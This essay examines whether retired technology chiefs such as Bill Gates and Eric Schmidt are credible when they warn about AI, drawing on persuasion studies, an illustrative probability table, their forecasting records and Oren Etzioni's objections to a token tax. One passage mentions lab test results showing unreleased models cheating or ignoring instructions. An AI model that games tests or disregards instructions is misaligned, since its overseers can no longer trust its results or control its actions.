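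Schmidt's government work draws his attention to threats from abroad. That work has little to do with employment, which may be why he could joke about lawyers in his TED talk while Gates was coming to see paralegals as among the first workers at risk. His government work also encourages him to treat American leadership as part of the solution, although his own paper describes how one country's attempt to get too far ahead could start a war.

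## Is a retired chief's warning more credible than a sitting chief's?

People usually find a speaker more convincing when the claim goes against the speaker's own interests. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have suited him. But when he argued for stronger law enforcement, he was very persuasive and did about as well as the prosecutor, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*.

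By that reasoning, a warning about AI should sound more convincing from Nadella, who sells it, than from Gates. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners suspect. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly, at some financial risk, or gradually, at the risk of ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had ties to industry, others that he had ties to environmental groups. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

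Participants thought the lawyer with environmental ties was sincere, but they suspected him of knowledge bias, meaning his background had skewed his view of the facts. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants suspected reporting bias, meaning he might know the truth but wouldn't say it. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. He was more persuasive when he defended the river despite having ties to industry, or when he defended it in front of the company's workers, because the most likely remaining explanation was that the river was in danger.

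Gates accuses sitting chiefs of reporting bias, meaning that they hold back what they believe. He has less reason to hold back himself, but a listener could suspect him of knowledge bias, meaning that his years of work on epidemics have skewed his view of engineered diseases. The same listener could suspect that Schmidt's years at the Pentagon have skewed his view of China. Retirement therefore gives listeners less reason to suspect reporting bias, but they may still suspect knowledge bias.

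The effect isn't completely reliable. Wood cites nine earlier studies in which speakers who said something unexpected generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people. But in a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility and was still as persuasive as a speaker the participants knew nothing about. Wood also expected the effect to weaken with extreme claims. A listener who finds a claim outlandish won't conclude that the speaker made it because it's true, even if making it harmed the speaker. Some listeners may react this way to Gates's remark about a billion deaths.

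The speaker also matters less to listeners who care more about the topic. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message from a likable or unlikable speaker who made either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic afterward were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something else were swayed by likability instead. The study tested likability, not honesty, but the result suggests that a member of Congress drafting an AI law will care less about who Gates is than a voter who sees him on television will.

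The voter may also forget who gave the warning. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes the "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message after forgetting its source. Any advantage or disadvantage Gates has as a speaker may therefore fade.

In these experiments, the researchers made the speaker's interests obvious, but in the AI debate people disagree about what the speaker's interests are. Someone who thinks Amodei's warnings frighten investors will see them as going against his own interest, while someone who thinks they make his product sound powerful will see them as advertising.

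Also, the experiments measured only whether people believed the speaker. In the pollution study, the lawyer's background and audience changed how convincing he was but had no bearing on whether his claims about the river were true.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

To judge how credible a warning is, a listener needs to know how much more often the speaker warns when the danger is severe than when it isn't. Nobody has measured this for technology chiefs, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

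Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger from AI is severe. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to this listener, the danger is severe in 300. Suppose also that a sitting chief, who has a lot to lose, warns in 30% of the severe worlds and 10% of the others. That makes 90 correct warnings and 70 false alarms, so once the listener hears a warning, the chance that the danger is severe rises to 90 out of 160, or about 56%.

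A retired chief has less to lose and speaks more freely. He warns in 80% of the severe worlds but also in 40% of the others, which gives 240 correct warnings and 280 false alarms. His warning raises the listener's belief that the danger is severe to only about 46%. He warns much more often than the sitting chief when the danger is real, but he also raises four times as many false alarms.

| | Warns if the danger is severe | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
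|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting chief | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |
| Retired chief | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Retired chief who seldom raises false alarms | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

A retired chief's silence about AI risk is more reassuring than a sitting chief's, because a retired chief who was worried would probably have said so. This is true only if the retired chief is willing to comment on the subject at all. Steve Ballmer and Larry Page have said little about the dangers of AI since they left their jobs, but that isn't very reassuring if they just don't want to discuss it.

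The sitting chief's warning is more informative because he is three times as likely to give it when the danger is severe as when it isn't, while the retired chief is only twice as likely. Having more to lose doesn't guarantee a better ratio, though. If the pressure of office halved both of the retired chief's rates, to 40% and 20%, a warning would still raise the listener's belief to 46%. The pressure makes a warning more informative only if it discourages false alarms more than correct warnings. It probably does in many cases, since a chief executive would want to be fairly sure before saying something that could upset customers and investors. But if warnings help his company, he may give them whether or not the danger is severe, in which case the listener learns nothing from them.

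The last row of the table shows that a retired chief's warning can be more credible than a sitting chief's. If he speaks freely when the danger is severe but warns in only 10% of the cases where it isn't, his warning raises the belief that the danger is severe to 77%, compared with 56% for the sitting chief's. Whether Gates deserves more weight than a sitting chief therefore depends largely on how often he raises false alarms.

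Hearing from both men should raise the listener's belief further, but only if they reached their views separately. With the numbers in the first two rows, two independent warnings would raise it to 72%. Several heads of AI laboratories called for a slower pace within weeks of Gates's essay, but Gates had been talking to people like them and relied partly on what they told him. So his warning and theirs should count for less than two independent ones.

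Listeners may also change their minds about the speaker instead of the danger. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people trusted a source less after it made a claim they found unlikely. This can be sensible, since repeated implausible claims are a reason to doubt whoever makes them. But it means that the same warning from Gates may convince people who already fear AI that he is more trustworthy, and people who think the fears are silly that he is less so.

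### What Gates and Schmidt can still see

Gates has often seen new AI systems before the public did. He had worked with OpenAI since 2016, according to Fortune (2023), and in 2022 its leaders came to his house to demonstrate what would soon become ChatGPT. He also talks to people who run AI companies, which few outside experts can do.

But much of what alarmed Gates in 2026 was available to everyone. Claude Code was already on sale. To support his fear of losing control of AI, he pointed GeekWire to an 11 August episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in which Ryan Greenblatt discussed the problem. Greenblatt is an expert, but anyone who wants to judge his argument can listen to it directly.

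The head of a laboratory can look at test results for unreleased models and ask how often those models cheat or ignore instructions. Gates and Schmidt have to rely on what others choose to tell them. This difference in access matters most for loss of control, because the people who train a model are likely to see it misbehave first. It matters less for jobs, where Gates can use the same employment figures as everyone else, and for China's progress, which Schmidt can partly judge from models that anyone can download.

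Gates sometimes seems out of touch even with the public debate. He told Semafor he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy, as Tech Brew reported, adding that Amodei might disagree. Three years earlier, Gates and hundreds of other people had signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

Schmidt drew criticism in 2024 for remarks about Google, which he had already left. In a talk at Stanford, he said the company had decided that work-life balance, going home early and working from home were more important than winning, and suggested this was why start-ups were beating it at AI. When the video spread that August, a union of Google workers instead blamed understaffing and changing priorities. Schmidt told The Wall Street Journal that he had misspoken about Google's working hours and regretted the error, and Stanford took the video down.

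He had held no role at Google for four years, so he may well have been relying on old impressions or gossip. But the withdrawal doesn't prove he was wrong. Sergey Brin called for a 60-hour week six months later, which suggests he too thought people should work harder. The episode also shows that a retired chief can come under pressure to retract a statement, even though Google could no longer fire him.

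### Their record as forecasters

Gates's older mistaken forecasts were mostly too optimistic about technology. In 2001 he predicted that tablets would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America within five years. In 2004 he said that spam would be solved in two years. The most famous bad forecast attributed to him is that 640K of memory should be enough for anyone. When an interviewer asked whether he had said it, he replied, "No, I never did," according to The Singju Post.

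Gates has more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. When Nadella wanted to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, Gates told him he would "burn this billion dollars", according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI won't plateau before surpassing human intelligence*. In 2022 he thought OpenAI would need two or three years to pass the biology exam he set it, but it needed a few months. In October 2023 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think the technology behind ChatGPT had reached a plateau. The Windows Central title indicates that he has since changed his mind.

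His record of underestimating AI makes him moderately more credible, because someone with that record isn't in the habit of raising false alarms about what AI can do. He therefore looks more like the last row of the table than the middle one. But he was also wrong three times about how fast AI would improve, and he may now be overcorrecting. The sitting chief judged the OpenAI investment better than he did.

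Gates's warnings about jobs have a weaker record than his judgement of the technology would suggest. He first proposed a robot tax in 2017, and Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) disputed his view of automation the same month in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*. American unemployment then fell to about 3.5% before the pandemic. Gates was talking about the next 20 years, so he could still be right, but anyone who acted on his warning in 2017 would have acted early.

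It is too early to judge some of Bill Gates's other forecasts. While promoting his memoir in 2025, he predicted that within a decade AI tutors and doctors would be available to everyone and better than most human ones, according to TechRadar's *Why Bill Gates is wrong about AI*. GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words* quotes his August 2026 forecast that robots able to do physical jobs were only a couple of years away, which can be checked in 2028.

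His best-known successful prediction is his 2015 warning about a pandemic. He deserves credit for making it when few politicians were interested, though many epidemiologists had been saying the same thing. But a single pandemic can't show whether his probabilities are generally accurate, especially since his prediction allowed for one at any time in the rest of his life.

Schmidt tends to expect change too soon. In December 2011 he predicted that by the following summer most televisions in shops would have Google TV built in, which didn't happen. In April 2025 he said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. AI did become very good at programming, but most programmers kept their jobs. Both times he overestimated how easily a new technology would change the world around it.

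Schmidt has also repeatedly reduced his estimate of America's lead over China. In May 2024 he put it at two or three years, and by 2026 at less than six months. The lead must have shrunk somewhat, because Chinese laboratories improved quickly. But his first estimate was probably too high, since in January 2025 China's DeepSeek released a model that came close to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. His national security experience doesn't seem to have given him an especially accurate view of the competition.

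### The case against Gates as a messenger

Gates accuses other executives of hiding what they think, but his own record of candour in office is poor. In a videotaped deposition in 1998 for the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, he argued about the meaning of ordinary words such as "concerned" and said he couldn't remember some of his own emails. An appeals court later overturned an order to split up the company but upheld the finding that it had illegally protected its monopoly. A critic could reasonably say that Gates is a strange person to complain about evasive executives. But the deposition also supports his claim that sitting chiefs don't always say what they know, because he was one at the time.

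Gates's contact with Jeffrey Epstein is a more recent problem. It lasted from 2011 until at least late 2014, according to Fortune (2026), although Epstein had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor. Gates told a House committee in June 2026 that he ended the contact after realising Epstein "would never deliver" on his philanthropic promises. PBS's *What to know about Bill Gates' relationship with Jeffrey Epstein* reports that he also said Epstein had tried to use information about Gates's affairs to pressure him into resuming contact.

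Democrats on the committee disagreed about how open Gates had been. Raja Krishnamoorthi called him "not terribly forthcoming or candid", while Robert Garcia said he was answering the questions. Melanie Stansbury said Gates had acknowledged that he considered his relationship with Epstein an acceptable way to reach wealthy donors. The relationship is evidence of bad judgement about people, and anyone relying on Gates's account of private conversations may reasonably consider it, but it has little to do with whether AI can help someone design a virus. Gates calls the relationship a "huge mistake" and accepts that it could make people give his views less weight.

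His wealth also makes him an awkward spokesman for workers who lose their livelihoods. AFP reports that he still has deep financial ties to technology, although he says the profits will go to his foundation.

He may also want his influence back. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that he took up the cause while emerging from a long period of scandal, after pulling out of an AI conference in February. Warning of a grave new danger gives people a reason to listen to him about something other than Epstein. But nobody has produced evidence that this was his motive, and he had expressed concern about AI on and off since 2015. Antagonizing his own industry and the Trump administration was also an odd way to seek an easy return to public life.

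Gates replies that his history makes the warning stronger. He told The New York Times that it was perhaps "even more poignant" for an "innovation lover" to be scared. The pollution experiment supports his view of how people will react, since the lawyer was more convincing when he went against his background. The probability example also supports him, provided that people who love innovation rarely raise false alarms about it.

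The argument has limits, though. Gates wasn't purely an enthusiast before 2026; he had already proposed a robot tax. His August essay was news because people didn't expect it from him, but he has since given many interviews, written to Congress and considered funding a campaign, so people now expect him to warn about AI. He has said he might be the "shrillest voice" on the subject. Listeners learn less from each further warning unless it comes with new evidence.

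Schmidt could make a weaker version of the same reply. He used to mock fears about AI and now shares some of them, which is also a surprising change. But his usual message, that America needs to compete harder with China, is what most people would expect from a former Pentagon adviser.

### Etzioni's objections

A listener can avoid most of these doubts about Gates by judging his arguments directly. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did this the week the essay appeared. He was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Gates's Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

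In his column *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni accepts that AI is hurting young workers. He cites Stanford researchers who found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The same researchers see no widespread job losses across the economy, and US unemployment was 4.1% in July. Etzioni says the damage comes from jobs that companies never advertise, which would explain why it is hard to see in the overall figures.

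He also supports the robot tax, because he agrees with Gates that the tax system favours robots over workers. His main objection is to the token tax. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and Etzioni compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes. A school class that uses an AI tutor for calculus uses tokens constantly, whereas a model that replaces 40 call-centre workers might need relatively few. The tax could therefore fall more heavily on the class than on the company. Gates wants to exempt beneficial uses, which would help the class, but someone would have to decide what each token is used for.

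The falling price of AI makes the tax hard to set. In November 2022, a million tokens from a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20. By October 2024, they cost seven cents. A 10% tax on those tokens would have fallen from $2 to less than a cent. A fixed charge of $2 would still have raised $2, but by 2024 it would have been nearly 30 times the price of the tokens. People use far more tokens as they get cheaper, so total revenue might still grow, a possibility Etzioni doesn't discuss.

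He thinks the tax would also be impossible to collect. People can run models on laptops and phones, or on servers in a country that doesn't tax them, and a tax on American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper. This is a serious objection, and Gates made a similar one in 2023, when he told ABC News that pausing only "the good guys" would probably hurt them. A government could still tax large companies that buy AI through the main American providers, but it would have to watch for companies that switch away from those providers.

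Etzioni objects to the new institutions because Gates says they will take years but also says the world must not move slowly. He would use the regulators America already has. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI that diagnoses patients, and banking regulators can act when a model unfairly refuses someone a mortgage. He is right that this would be quicker, but it works better for mortgages than for engineered diseases, because it isn't obvious which existing agency would check whether a new model can design a pathogen.

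Etzioni's most original criticism concerns the jobs that Gates would reserve for people. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government expects about 765,000 openings a year until 2034. About a third of the aides are immigrants, so stricter immigration enforcement could worsen the shortage. If only people may do the work and there aren't enough of them, the families who can pay most will get the care. Gates's idea came partly from watching the people who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease, and Etzioni points out that they were there because someone could afford them. Etzioni would raise carers' pay and use machines for the hours that nobody covers.

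Etzioni sits on the board of the company behind ElliQ, an AI companion for older people, and he recommends the product in the column. He discloses the board seat and says he joined because ElliQ extends what a carer can do instead of replacing one. A reader who dismisses his argument because of the board seat, or Gates's because of his wealth, still doesn't know how many carers America needs.

Rejecting a claim only because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, but a speaker's motive is still a good reason to check the claim. In the experiment reported in *Beware of vested interests*, a speaker cited a table of figures about chocolate milk that contradicted his claim. People read the table more accurately when he was an industry lobbyist arguing for the product than when the same lobbyist argued against it. But suspicion helped only because they had a table to read.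 The effect didn't appear with a health insurance spokesperson, who also had a vested interest, so people don't always notice when they should be suspicious.

Readers can check Etzioni's claim about carers against official employment figures, and Gates's claim about robots against the tax code. They can't check what executives told Gates in private, so they have to decide how far to trust him. The deposition, the Epstein meetings and his wish to persuade governments are all relevant to that decision.
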